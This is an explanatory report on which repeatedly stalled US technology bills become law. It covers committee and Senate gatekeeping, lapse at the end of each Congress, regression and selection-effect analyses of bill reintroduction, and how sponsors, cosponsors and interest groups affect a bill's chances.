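# What predicts whether repeatedly stalled technology bills become law

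## How does a technology bill stall, and what counts as passing?

The United States Congress makes federal law through two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 members and a Senate with 100. A proposed law, called a bill, normally becomes law once both chambers have passed the same text and the president has signed it. Members introduce thousands of bills every year, but most never receive a vote and very few become law. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each numbered two-year term, which is also called a Congress. Members can reintroduce them in the next Congress, and many do. Bills on online privacy and children's online safety have returned in one Congress after another. Some technology proposals became law after a decade of reintroduction, while others are still being reintroduced. The 2026 bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, will also lapse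 in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

To explain why some repeatedly stalled bills passed and others did not, we need to know where bills stall. We also need a rule for what counts as passing, which is harder to establish.

### From introduction to signature

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill without anyone's permission. The bill gets a number, beginning with H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate, and goes to the committee that handles its subject. From then on, its progress depends on gatekeepers, the people and bodies that can keep it from a vote.

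The first person who can stall a bill is the committee chair. A chair who dislikes a bill, or has no time for it, can keep it from advancing without opposing it in public, by not holding a hearing or a committee vote. According to the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), House committees sent 557 House bills to the full chamber in 2024, and Senate committees sent 324 Senate bills. Members introduced 5,744 bills that year, on top of about 10,000 the year before.

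Committee approval makes a bill eligible for a floor vote, meaning a vote by the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders control the agenda, the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority passes the bill. Leaders don't have time to bring up every approved bill, so bills wait on a calendar and many never leave it. When the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, 785 measures were still waiting on the House and Senate calendars, 500 of them in the Senate. As of July 31, 2026, 528 were waiting in the 119th Congress, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026).

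The Senate's queue is longer partly because of its rules. Senators handle routine business by unanimous consent, so one senator can block a quick vote by objecting. A hold is advance notice of such an objection. The majority leader can get around a hold, but doing so takes days of floor time and 60 votes for cloture, the motion that ends debate. A filibuster uses unlimited debate, or the threat of it, to keep a bill from reaching a vote. Budget reconciliation exempts certain tax and spending bills from the 60-vote requirement, but rules for companies seldom qualify.

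Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed bills through the three Congresses from 2017 to early 2023. About 550 Senate bills per Congress got past committee. Of these, 49% died in the Senate in the first Congress and 37% in the last. For House bills that got past committee in the House, the figure was about 25%.

A bill that passes one chamber starts again in the other. In each of those Congresses, more than 700 House-passed bills reached the Senate, and 56% to 61% of them received no Senate action, not even a hearing. Only 2% to 5% died on the Senate floor. Volden and Wiseman found that House-passed bills died much more often from inaction in committee, although the filibuster gets most of the blame for the Senate's reputation. Holds and filibusters probably account for some of that inaction, since a chair has little reason to spend time on a bill that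 cannot get 60 votes, but the counts don't show how much.

Even a bill that both chambers like can fail if they pass different versions. The traditional remedy is a conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate a single text. Congress now rarely uses one, and the official record for 2024 shows no bill in conference and no conference report. Party leaders and committee chairs now settle most differences informally, or one chamber accepts the other's text. The effort to make health insurers cover mental illness on equal terms shows how easily a bill can stall at this stage. *The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller 2018), a dissertation on repeated bills, traces the effort from 1996. The Senate passed a version in September 2007, and the House passed its own in March 2008 by 268 votes to 148. Negotiators had a workable compromise by the summer, but it stalled when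 the party conventions and the presidential election took priority. It became law that autumn only because congressional leaders needed something popular to help pass the $700 billion rescue of the banks.

The president acts last and stops the fewest bills. In the 118th Congress, President Biden vetoed 13 measures and Congress overrode none of the vetoes, according to the Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final*. Twelve were joint resolutions, nearly all of them attempts to cancel agency rules, and the other was a bill to create new judgeships. In the first session of the 119th Congress, President Trump vetoed two bills, one about a Colorado water pipeline and the other about a tribal reserve in Florida, according to that session's *House Calendars, Final*. A veto threat can also keep leaders from scheduling a vote, which a count of vetoes would not show.

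### Why unfinished bills die every two years

Voters elect the whole House every two years. Each new House chooses its leaders, adopts its rules, fills its committees and treats the old House's business as closed. Two thirds of senators keep their seats through any election, but bills pending in the Senate also lapse because both chambers of the same Congress have to pass a bill. Within a Congress, bills carry over from the first year to the second.

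The end of a Congress is a formality. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) records that the Senate met at 11:45:02 a.m. on January 3, 2025, and adjourned for good eight seconds later. The House's entry for the same day lists one new bill, H.R. 10564, which lapsed almost immediately.

A dead bill loses its number, its cosponsors, its committee approval and any vote one chamber has taken. The text and the work behind it survive. González-Aller, who worked in a House office, recalls that on the first day a supervisor divided the congresswoman's existing bills among the new staff. They updated the statistics and terminology, checked the drafts with advocacy groups and filed them again. This takes far less work than writing a new bill, which is one reason old proposals are so common.

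The deadline also means that many bills become law near the end of a Congress. Public laws are numbered in the order they are signed, and by that numbering, 167 of the 118th Congress's 274 laws, more than half of the two-year total, were signed in the last six weeks, on or after November 25, 2024.

### How many bills become law

No single official table gives the number of bills and laws for a whole Congress, but their numbering allows a close estimate. For the 118th Congress, the National Archives lists 34 public laws from the first session (*118th Congress*) and 240 from the second. For the 119th, it lists 72 from the first session (*119th Congress*) and 77 from the second as of November 23, 2026 (*Public Laws*).

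| | 118th Congress (2023 to January 2025) | 119th Congress (to November 23, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| House bills, by highest known number | 10,564 | 10,167 |
| Senate bills, by highest number among the laws | 5,355 | 4,530 |
| Public laws | 274 | 149 |
| Laws per 100 bills | about 1.7 | about 1.0 |

The Senate figures are minimums, so the true rates are slightly lower. The 119th Congress is unfinished, so its rate of 1.0 is not evidence of a collapse. The 118th had enacted at most 107 laws by the same date in 2024, and the 119th is well ahead of that pace. Part of its lead comes from 25 joint resolutions, most of which cancelled agency rules. Excluding them, the 119th had enacted 124 laws.

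The rate has fallen over a longer period. González-Aller reports that 4% of the 73,303 bills introduced in the House between 1995 and 2015 reached the president's desk.

This kind of average combines very different bills. González-Aller notes that bills naming buildings make up many of the laws, and that bills transferring small plots of land are also common and often succeed. A typical public lands bill moves a park boundary or gives a parcel to a county. One law from 2026 lifts restrictions on a piece of land in Paducah, Kentucky. Such bills pass more easily because they cost little and have few opponents outside the district, whereas a bill to expand a welfare programme costs far more and tends to divide the parties.

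A base rate of 1.7%, the share of bills one would expect to pass before knowing anything about a particular bill, is probably too high for bills that put duties on large technology companies. Such bills have organised opponents with money at stake and no local constituency waiting for them. Still, two of the 49 bills enacted from the 119th Congress's first session were of this kind: S. 146, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, and S. 1582, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

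### When are two bills the same bill?

All these rates treat each numbered bill as a separate attempt and count only the bill the president signs as a success, so they miss ideas that become law through another bill. In LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson give the example of car safety. In the mid-1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a junior member of the Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to strengthen federal regulation of vehicle safety, but it stalled. Early the next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill that reused much of Ribicoff's language and steered it into law in 1966. Counting by bill number makes Ribicoff's bill a failure, even though much of it passed under Magnuson's.

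The opposite error is also possible, because a bill's number can become law with new contents. The 2010 health care law bears the number of a seven-page bill on mortgage help for military personnel. H.R. 6500 was titled as an extension of a trade programme, but in August 2026 senators were debating it as the vehicle for a stopgap funding bill, and in September it became the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson estimate that about half of all bills that become law do so as "hitchhikers" inside other bills, so counts of separate acts miss many of them.

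Reintroducing a bill in later Congresses adds to the difficulty because its sponsor may change as well. González-Aller's dissertation distinguishes four types of recycling. In legislative recycling, the same sponsor tries again. Heather Wilson, a Republican from New Mexico, introduced a tax credit for teachers in low-income schools four times between 2002 and 2007. Strategic recycling moves a bill to a sponsor better placed to advance it. Patricia Schroeder, a Democrat, introduced the Child Support Responsibility Act when Democrats controlled the House, and Nancy Johnson, a Republican, took it up in the next Congress, after Republicans had gained control. Legacy recycling follows a sponsor's retirement or death. Walter Capps of California died nine months into his first term, and his widow, Lois Capps, won his seat and reintroduced his bill to end a Medicare waiting period for people with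 the nerve disease ALS. In companion recycling, members file the proposal in both chambers. The Newborn Screening Saves Lives Act had House and Senate versions in three Congresses without success, and the Senate version became law in the fourth.

González-Aller's statistics cover only the same-sponsor type. The method removes the year and punctuation from each title, then looks for exact matches among bills by the same member. A computer can apply this rule to decades of bills, and the rule avoids pairing unrelated bills that share a name, but it misses every bill that changed its title or sponsor.

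Comparing the texts of two bills doesn't always show whether they are versions of the same proposal. The Congressional Data Coalition's *How to Track Legislative Memes* describes BillMap, a tool that labels two bills identical above a 95% match, nearly identical above 80%, and unrelated below 10%. BillMap's developer, Ari Hershowitz, found that experts often treat two bills as one even when the wording differs a good deal. For example, the House and Senate versions of a 2021 bill on training dogs for veterans had the same title and purpose, but the Senate version had two extra sections, and the main section differed in many places.

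Content is the better test for studying what eventually gets a proposal enacted. From here on, two bills count as the same if they address the same problem with the same or nearly the same legal requirements, regardless of sponsor or title. Companion bills in one Congress count as a single proposal, and a reintroduction is a filing in a later Congress. A bill has stalled if members have introduced it in at least two Congresses without its becoming law, or if it passed one chamber and then died. A bill passes when it becomes law, either as a separate act or as text inside another.

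This definition requires judgement that title matching does not, especially when only part of a bill survives. If Congress enacts a privacy bill's advisory commission but drops its duties on companies, the bill's supporters would not accept that it had passed. The large statistical studies need rules that a computer can apply, so their results describe a narrower group of bills than the case histories do. A count based on titles and sponsors treats a proposal that passes under a new sponsor and a new name, as Ribicoff's did, as a failure.

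### What is a technology bill?

In this report, a technology bill is one that sets legal duties or limits for the people who make, sell or use a technology, such as a bill on data privacy, online platforms, digital currencies or AI. We exclude bills that only fund research because they impose no requirements on an industry and so meet a different kind of resistance.

Too few digital technology bills have stalled for years and then become law to reveal much of a pattern, so this report also draws on three older laws that passed after years of failed attempts: the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the 2008 ban on genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers, and the 2016 overhaul of chemical safety law. Each dealt with a technical subject that the affected companies knew more about than most legislators did, and each imposed costs on an identifiable industry while spreading the benefits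 thinly across the public. Their histories are also complete, whereas a privacy bill that failed in 2024 may still pass.

Bills on oil tankers and industrial chemicals are only partly comparable to bills on AI. Tankers and chemicals change slowly, so a bill drafted in one Congress still fitted the problem ten years later. An AI bill may need rewriting before it is filed again, possibly so much that it is no longer the same bill.

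## Does reintroducing a bill improve its chances?

Reintroducing a dead bill helps in one sense, because a bill that nobody files again almost never becomes law. It is harder to say whether a reintroduced bill is more likely to pass than a new one. If a bill has failed in three Congresses, its sponsor has had six years to fix the text and win support, which could give the fourth filing a better chance than a new bill. But whatever stopped the bill three times may still be there, and that could make its chances worse.

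On average, reintroduced bills do somewhat worse than new ones. But the gap could come entirely from which bills get reintroduced, and there is little reason to think that reintroducing a bill hurts its chances.

### What 36 years of House bills show

The main evidence comes from González-Aller's regressions on 105,636 House bills from 1979 to 2015. The data start in 1979 because the House lifted its limit of 25 cosponsors per bill that year. Under the limit, members showed support by filing duplicates of each other's bills, which would have distorted any count of reintroduced bills.

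González-Aller counted how many times each bill's sponsor had introduced a bill with that title, so a new bill scores 1 and its first reintroduction scores 2. González-Aller then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each condition multiplies the odds of an outcome while the other measured conditions stay fixed. The other conditions included the sponsor's party, seniority, committee posts and ideology, and the bill's importance and number of cosponsors.

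| Outcome | Bills | Coefficient | Odds ratio for each further filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves committee | 105,636 | −0.12 | 0.89 |
| Passes the House | 105,636 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| Becomes law | 105,636 | −0.24 | 0.79 |
| Becomes law, among bills that passed the House | 10,378 | −0.16 | 0.85 |

A coefficient in this kind of model is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so a coefficient of −0.24 means an odds ratio of *e* to the power −0.24, or about 0.79. If a bill has a 2% chance of becoming law, its odds are 0.02 divided by 0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying those odds by 0.79 gives 0.0161, which is a chance of about 1.6%.

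Because the variable is a count, the coefficient of −0.24 applies to each additional filing, not to the gap between new bills and all recycled bills. In the model, each refiling multiplies the odds by 0.79. By the fourth filing, the odds are about half (0.79 cubed) of what they were at the first, and the 2% chance has become 1%.

The estimate is fairly precise, with a standard error that puts the odds ratio between about 0.74 and 0.83. One more filing has a modest effect compared with some other factors in the same model. A bill whose sponsor is in the majority party has odds about 1.7 times as high as one whose sponsor is in the minority, so it takes two extra filings to cancel that advantage. Minor bills, such as those naming buildings, have odds more than six times as high as the odds for other bills.

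Even if these figures are taken at face value, reintroducing a bill raises its overall chance of becoming law. A bill that starts with a 2% chance would have chances of 1.6%, 1.2% and 1.0% in the next three Congresses. Its combined chance over all four would be about 5.7%, nearly three times its chance if the sponsor filed it only once.

The figures are also much less reliable for bills with long histories, such as a technology bill that has come back for a decade. In González-Aller's data, 63,324 titles appeared once, 11,877 appeared twice, 2,718 appeared three times and 886 appeared four times, and the numbers drop quickly after that. The model assumes that each additional filing lowers the odds by the same factor, but there are few sixth filings to check that against.

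### Why the pass rate can fall when no bill's chance does

The regression doesn't establish González-Aller's interpretation that a bill will "either succeed on its first introduction, or will struggle" after that. Because it applies one constant multiplier, it cannot distinguish a sharp drop after the first try from a slow decline or a dip followed by a recovery. González-Aller raises the possibility that some bills must be reintroduced a certain number of times before they can advance, but leaves it for later research.

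The bigger difficulty is selection. Congress passes the easier bills, so those left to be reintroduced are harder to pass, on average, than the original set.

Suppose sponsors introduce 1,000 new bills and reintroduce every one that fails. One hundred of the bills are strong, and each has a 50% chance of passing in any Congress. The other 900 are weak, and each has a 1% chance. These chances never change.

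| Congress | Strong bills filed | Weak bills filed | Expected laws | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 900 | 59 | 5.9% |
| Second | 50 | 891 | 34 | 3.6% |
| Third | 25 | 882 | 21 | 2.4% |

In the first Congress, 50 strong bills and 9 weak ones become law, so the second Congress starts with 50 strong bills and 891 weak ones. Half the remaining strong bills pass, but they make up a smaller share of all bills, so the overall pass rate drops. A strong bill is still exactly as likely to pass on its third try as on its first, even though the last column alone would suggest that a bill's chances fall after its first failure. By the end of the third Congress, about 87 of the 100 strong bills have become law.

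In this example, selection alone is more than enough to produce a result like González-Aller's. The odds of passing fall by about 40% between the first filing and the second, compared with 21% in the regression. The fall in the regression is smaller partly because real bills don't fall into such distinct groups, and partly because the regression adjusts for some of the differences between them.

If reintroduction instead raised every bill's odds by half, a strong bill's chance would go from 50% to 60%, and a weak bill's from 1% to about 1.5%. The second Congress would then pass about 43 of its 941 bills, or 4.6%, which is still lower than the first Congress's 5.9%. So the coefficient can be negative when reintroduction has no effect, and even when it helps every bill that comes back.

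The amount of selection depends on how widely bills differ at the start, and they differ a lot. According to First Branch Forecast's *Do 218 Co-Sponsors Make a Difference?* (2018), 22% of House bills with at least 218 sponsors, a majority of the chamber, became law between 1999 and 2016, compared with 3.5% of all bills. González-Aller's regressions account for the number of cosponsors but omit many other things that make a bill hard to pass, including its cost, the strength of its opponents and its subject.

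The omission of bills' subject areas is important because González-Aller found elsewhere in the dissertation that recycling varies by subject. Members recycle bills most on civil rights, crime and family law, social welfare, labour, the economy and health, where fewer than 3% of bills become law. They recycle least on trade, transport, agriculture, energy, public lands and defence, where 3.9% to about 10% become law. A recycled bill is therefore more likely than a new one to be on a subject such as social welfare, where even new bills rarely become law. Some of the −0.24 must reflect this difference in subject.

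The pattern over members' careers also looks like selection. By a House member's tenth year, about 27% of the bills he or she introduces are repeats. In the third year, new and repeated bills become law at about the same rate. After the fifth, the rate for new bills rises with seniority, while the rate for repeats doesn't. González-Aller concludes that members learn how to write bills that pass on the first try, which is plausible. But a member who has served for ten years has also accumulated proposals that failed in four or five Congresses, and those are unlikely to do as well as new ones.

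### How the count goes wrong

All of this assumes that the count of repeats is accurate, and it often isn't. González-Aller gives the example of Lucille Roybal-Allard, a California Democrat who filed 12 bills between 1996 and 2013 to protect the jobs and incomes of people escaping domestic abuse. The proposal was first called the Battered Women's Employment Protection Act, then the Victims' Economic Security and Safety Act, then the Security and Financial Empowerment Act. In 2007 two of its parts also appeared as separate bills. Under the title rule, these 12 filings count as five different proposals, three of which were never repeated.

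The regressions also don't count a bill as reintroduced when its sponsor changes. The Health Equity and Accountability Act, a bill to reduce racial and ethnic gaps in health care, was introduced in the House eight times between 2003 and 2018. The Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses take turns introducing it. Six of those introductions fall within the years the regressions cover, and each had a different sponsor, so none counts as a repeat even though the bill was reintroduced regularly.

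The effect of these errors depends on which bills change names or sponsors. When a hopeless old bill gets a new title, it is counted as new and lowers the pass rate for new bills, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. When a committee chair takes over a promising old bill and gets it passed, as Warren Magnuson did with car safety, it is counted as a new bill that passed on its first try, which makes the gap look larger. The second error seems more serious for this question because sponsors have the most reason to hand over a bill when it might pass.

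Many bills also lose their sponsor after four or five filings, because House members served about nine years on average. If a colleague adopts the bill, the count restarts at one. Otherwise the proposal drops out, and the result of another attempt is unknown. The data run from 1979 to January 2015, so a proposal from the early 1970s counts as new if its sponsor filed it in 1979, and a bill first filed in 2013 can't be followed into later Congresses.

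The count of repeats includes some bills that never stalled. Many federal programmes expire after a few years and need renewing. A member who passes one renewal and later files the next under the same title is counted as recycling a bill, although the earlier version succeeded. The count also includes bills that a member files twice in the same Congress. González-Aller found that repeats did best in the second year of a member's first term. A first term lasts one Congress, so nearly all of those repeats must have been second filings within it. A sponsor who files a bill again after a few months is often replacing it with a version that has more backing, not reviving a bill that died with the last Congress.

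The regressions also miss "hitchhikers", bills whose provisions become law as part of another bill. Parts of the health equity bill went into the 2010 health care law, for example, but every filing of it still counts as a failure. LegBranch's estimate of how common hitchhikers are covers only bills introduced in the same Congress as the law that absorbed them, so it leaves out stalled proposals from earlier Congresses.

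A fairer test would track proposals by content, regardless of sponsor, and compare similar failed bills that were or weren't reintroduced for reasons unrelated to their merits. A sponsor's narrow election defeat might provide one. Without such a comparison, González-Aller's numbers are not good evidence of what a sponsor gains or loses by filing a bill again. They are still useful for forecasting. If all anyone knows about a bill is that the same member has filed it three times before, its odds are somewhat below average.

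### Which bills come back

In the made-up example every failed bill returned. Real sponsors choose, and their choices change the mix of bills in the next Congress.

*Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) follows House bills from 2003 to 2023 and matches them by shared wording, which should catch many bills whose titles changed. Members were more likely to reintroduce failed bills that had more cosponsors, especially if the support came early or from members of the committee handling the bill. Public and media attention also made reintroduction more likely. An earlier version covering 2003 to 2019, *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), found that support from the sponsor's own party was also more strongly linked to reintroduction. Both versions explain their results by saying that members treat outside support as a sign of what a bill is worth to them.

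If that is right, failed bills with more support tend to be reintroduced more often than the weakest ones. That would make the pass rate fall less, and it makes it a little harder to attribute all of González-Aller's result to selection.

González-Aller also modelled reintroduction, using 74,901 first filings, with quite different results. Sponsors further from the political centre were more likely to reintroduce a bill. Prominent bills, meaning those mentioned in the yearly *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, had about 0.54 times the odds of being reintroduced that other bills had. Bills sent to a committee on which the sponsor sat were also less likely to be reintroduced.

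The two sets of findings seem to conflict because they cover different groups of bills. The 2025 work covers only failed bills, and in it media attention makes a return more likely. González-Aller's model also includes first filings that became law, and in it prominence makes a return less likely. Prominent bills pass more often, as do bills whose sponsor sits on the relevant committee, so fewer of them need to be reintroduced.

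Neither result helps much in predicting which returning bills will pass. A single member can reintroduce a bill, but enacting it requires the consent of every gatekeeper. Some factors, apparently including cosponsors, affect the chances of both in the same direction. Others have opposite effects, as when a sponsor far from the political centre is more likely to reintroduce a bill but less likely to see it become law.

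Members also have reasons to file bills they don't expect to pass. González-Aller interviewed people who had worked on the health equity bill, which had never received serious consideration. They wanted to have a text ready in case the politics changed, and to show voters and colleagues that they had not dropped the subject. "You can't let an issue die," one staff member said. Eight filings of a bill like that are evidence of commitment rather than of eight serious attempts to pass it.

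Most proposals don't last nearly that long. In *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005) took a stratified random sample of 60 proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990. They compared official summaries to find nearly identical bills in earlier and later Congresses, regardless of sponsor, and traced each proposal from its first appearance until it became law or disappeared. Random sampling was important because most research on policy change had looked at successes or famous controversies.

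Burstein and colleagues found that proposals were generally on the agenda for only a short time. The true share of short-lived proposals is probably even higher than in their sample, because a proposal filed in ten Congresses is ten times as likely as one filed once to be present in the Congress a researcher picks to study. They set out to measure how support rises and falls over a proposal's life, and did not test whether reintroducing a proposal improves its chances. But their finding does mean that a bill still being reintroduced after ten years is unusual. Someone has kept it going when most ideas of the same age have been abandoned, so comparing it with the average failed bill will be misleading.

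### Three idle Congresses, then a law

An average is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular bill, as the Newborn Screening Saves Lives Act shows. Hospitals test newborns for rare disorders with a few drops of blood from the heel, and each state decides which disorders to cover. Senator Chris Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in 2002 to help states test for more of them, and Roybal-Allard filed a House version a few months later. A subcommittee held a hearing in June 2002, according to *Newborn Screening Saves Lives Act of 2007* (2008), a report by the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health bills. The bill went no further in that Congress. Members reintroduced it in both chambers in each of the next two Congresses, but no committee acted on it.

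The bill moved quickly in its fourth Congress. Members filed it early in 2007, and Dodd then filed a new version, S. 1858, that included parts of a related bill. According to *Senate Bills*, a legislative tracker, the committee approved S. 1858 by voice vote in November 2007, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December. The House passed it in April 2008 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the president signed it on April 24.

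An observer of the first three Congresses could have learned little about the bill's chances from the number of filings. Other conditions had changed by 2007. Democrats had won both chambers, which put Dodd and Roybal-Allard in the majority. In 2004 the American College of Medical Genetics had recommended that every state test for a core set of 29 treatable disorders, and by the committee's count only 15 states and the District of Columbia required all 29. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita had shown that a disaster could disrupt testing, so the new bill called for a national emergency plan. The bill also had support from both parties. In the floor speech *Newborn Screening Saves Lives Act of 2007*, Reynolds (2008), one of the chief House sponsors, thanked the committee's chairman and senior minority member for working together to bring it to a vote.

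We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most. The bill was also much easier to pass than most technology bills, since it authorised $58.5 million for its first year and put no costly duties on an industry. Reintroduction kept a text and a group of sponsors available until conditions improved. González-Aller's regressions would not pick up this benefit, even in this case. The Office of the Federal Register's *Public Law 110-204* (2008) records that a House committee reported Roybal-Allard's bill, H.R. 3825, but that the Senate's version became law. In data made up only of House bills, H.R. 3825 counts as a bill that left committee and then failed.

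## Whose support predicts that a bill will pass?

By the time the newborn screening bill passed, its chief sponsors had moved from the minority party to the majority. Research on thousands of other bills suggests that such a change matters a lot. Bills do best when their backers control the agenda, above all when the sponsor chairs the committee that receives the bill. The number of backers and their money are much weaker predictors.

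### The sponsor

House bills are more likely to survive committee when their sponsors belong to the majority party, and this advantage switches sides when control of the House changes. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, counted the House bills that survived committee between 1993 and 2011. In the last Congress before Republicans took the House in 1995, committees approved 16.2% of Democrats' bills and 3.4% of Republicans'. In the next Congress, they approved 6.1% of Democrats' bills and 19.7% of Republicans'. The rates reversed again when Democrats regained the House in 2007. Many of the same members were filing bills before and after each change, so skill can't explain much of these reversals.

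The gap shrinks when researchers compare otherwise similar bills, partly because only majority members chair committees. Laband and Seals (2014), in *On the Importance of Inequality in Politics*, analysed 6,301 House bills from 2009 and 2010. They estimated that a majority-party sponsor added only about two percentage points to a bill's 10% chance of leaving committee. The sponsor's position on the committee that received the bill could matter far more:

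| Sponsor | Chance of leaving committee | Chance of passing the House |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the model | 10% | 5% |
| Sits on the committee | 13% | 7% |
| Chairs the committee | 36% | 22% |

Some of the chair's advantage may come from how committees reintroduce bills. A committee that heavily rewrites a bill often replaces it with a "clean bill", which has a new number and a chair as its sponsor and is almost certain to reach the floor. In *Determinants of legislative success in House committees*, Thomas and Grofman (1992) removed clean bills from a sample of every tenth House bill from 1981 to 1984. Sponsorship by the committee's chair still raised a bill's chance of leaving committee by 10.7 percentage points in 1981–82 and 14.4 in 1983–84. Sponsorship by the chair of one of its subcommittees raised it by 20.7 and 12.6 points.

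Chairs also get more bills enacted. In Eatough and Preece's *Crediting Invisible Work*, which covers the House from 1989 to early 2015, a chair had about 1.9 more bills enacted per Congress than an otherwise similar member. Being in the majority party added about 0.4. Chairs introduced around four more bills each, but at a pass rate of a few per cent, those extra bills would account for only a small fraction of one law.

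These figures help explain why sponsors hand bills over to better-placed colleagues. They don't show what would happen if a reluctant chair agreed to sponsor a bill, because chairs tend to sponsor bills they already intend to advance.

### Cosponsors

First Branch Forecast found that House bills sponsored by a majority of the chamber became law about six times as often as bills in general. The number of sponsors may not be the only reason, because a bill with 218 sponsors nearly always has members of both parties and several committee members among them.

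Laband and Seals tried to separate the effect of the number of cosponsors from the effect of their positions. With committee support held fixed, bills with more cosponsors were less likely to succeed. A bill with 22 cosponsors had a 10% chance of leaving committee and a 5% chance of passing the House, whereas one with 72 had a 5% chance of leaving committee and no chance of passing. The zero can't be right, since bills with far more than 72 cosponsors do pass, and it probably comes from fitting a straight line to the data. A safer conclusion is that additional cosponsors with no power over the bill add little. Laband and Seals found the same pattern in the duplicate bills that House members filed before 1967, when the House didn't yet allow cosponsors.

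Support from both parties on the committee seems to help more. Thomas and Grofman found that having at least two cosponsors from each party on the committee raised a bill's chance of leaving it by 14.1 percentage points in one Congress and 12.4 in the other. These estimates are less certain than those for chairs, and both fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Democrats controlled the House, each Democratic cosponsor on the committee added only 0.7 points.

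Laband and Seals report a much larger effect, with an additional committee cosponsor raising a bill's chance from 10% to 16%. The effect can't stay that large as cosponsors are added, because fifteen of them would raise the chance from 10% to 100%, so the smaller estimate is easier to believe.

Evidence on members' whole records also favours bipartisan support. In *Being an Effective Lawmaker From Day One*, Volden and Wiseman score members by how far their bills advance, giving important bills more weight. They reject the idea that members who draw cosponsors mainly from their own party do better than those who draw them from both parties.

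Even overwhelming support from both parties may not be enough to pass a bill. The Email Privacy Act would have required police to get a warrant before reading old emails held by a provider. It had more than 300 House cosponsors and passed the House 419 to 0 in April 2016. Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, led the effort in the Senate, where other senators proposed amendments that would have expanded the FBI's powers to obtain records. Lee and Leahy pulled the bill from the committee's agenda rather than accept the amendments, and it died. The House passed it again in 2017, but it died in the Senate again.

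### Do moderate bills go further?

Bipartisan support depends partly on what a bill proposes. It is hard to test whether moderate proposals do better, because most bills die without a vote that would show who supported them. To address this, Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2023), in *Pivots or Partisans?*, combined cosponsorships and votes with the public positions that interest groups take when members introduce a bill. They used these data to place 1,007 bills from 2007 to 2016 and the members of Congress on a single left-to-right scale.

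Of those bills, 853 made no progress, 120 passed one chamber and 34 became law. Bills that advanced further tended to be closer to the median legislator, the member with equal numbers of colleagues on either side. Bills that became law also tended to be further from the middle of the sponsor's party, which suggests that passing them often meant giving up something the party wanted.

With only 34 laws in the sample, it is hard to tell how much of this comes from moderation itself. Crosson and colleagues found that majority members and committee chairs write more moderate bills than other members. Those sponsors also have other advantages. In addition, some extreme bills were never meant to pass. A sponsor who moderates a serious bill might therefore gain less than the comparison suggests.

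A single left-right scale also fits some technology bills poorly. Lee's 2015 version of the email privacy proposal had 21 cosponsors from the Democratic side and nine Republicans, because it appealed to libertarian conservatives as well as liberals. The sponsor of such a bill can win votes from both parties without moving to the centre.

### Organised interests

Companies and campaign groups usually find it easier to stop a change than to get one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined 98 issues and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. The sample was random, which is rare in lobbying research. In a lecture about the project, Baumgartner (2008) counted 214 competing sides and 2,221 important participants, 40% of them government officials. According to the university magazine Endeavors, the team interviewed more than 300 people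 who had worked to change or defend policies between 1999 and 2002, then followed the issues for four years.

The 60% failure rate is not directly comparable to the more than 98% failure rate for bills, because an issue that attracts professional lobbyists is already unusual, the campaigns had four years to succeed, and a policy can change without a new statute.

Money was a poor predictor of who won, with resources explaining less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. In a later look at the project, Leech and Pfaff note that the groups with the most money usually weren't the most likely to win. Money may still have influence. Both sides of an issue often have wealthy allies, which would hide its effect, and money may matter more in deciding which issues get any lobbying at all.

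The mix of a bill's supporters seems to be more informative than their number or their campaign contributions. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, the political scientist Geoff Lorenz summarises his analysis of more than 4,700 newsworthy bills from 2005 to 2014. He counted how many different industries and causes were represented among each bill's supporters and opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group count as three. Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters were more diverse than their opponents. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than small ones, and campaign contributions made almost no difference.

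Lorenz argues that chairs have little committee time and don't want to waste it on bills that will die later. Support from many kinds of groups is a sign that members from many kinds of districts will want the bill. The pattern was stronger under divided government, when the parties split control of the House, Senate and presidency and a bill needs broader support.

Two Republican priorities from 2017 fit the pattern. The bill to replace the 2010 health care law failed, and its opponents were more diverse than its supporters. The tax cut that passed that year had more groups against it than for it, but the groups for it were more diverse. Senator Al Franken's Location Privacy Protection Act, a technology bill that would have restricted the tracking of people through their phones, is weaker evidence. It had two kinds of supporters and one kind of opponent when a committee approved it in 2012.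 By 2014 it had two kinds of opponents, and the committee didn't approve it, but one more kind of opponent is a small change.

### What a forecasting model can do

Researchers have also combined many of these clues in computer models. Yano and colleagues trained one on 45,191 House bills from 1993 to early 2009, then tested it on 6,571 bills from the next Congress. Like González-Aller, they used logistic regression, but to predict which bills would survive. The model gives a weight to each feature of a bill, such as a sponsor on the committee or the word "prohibit" in the title, then adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability of survival. It predicts that a bill will survive if this probability exceeds 50%.

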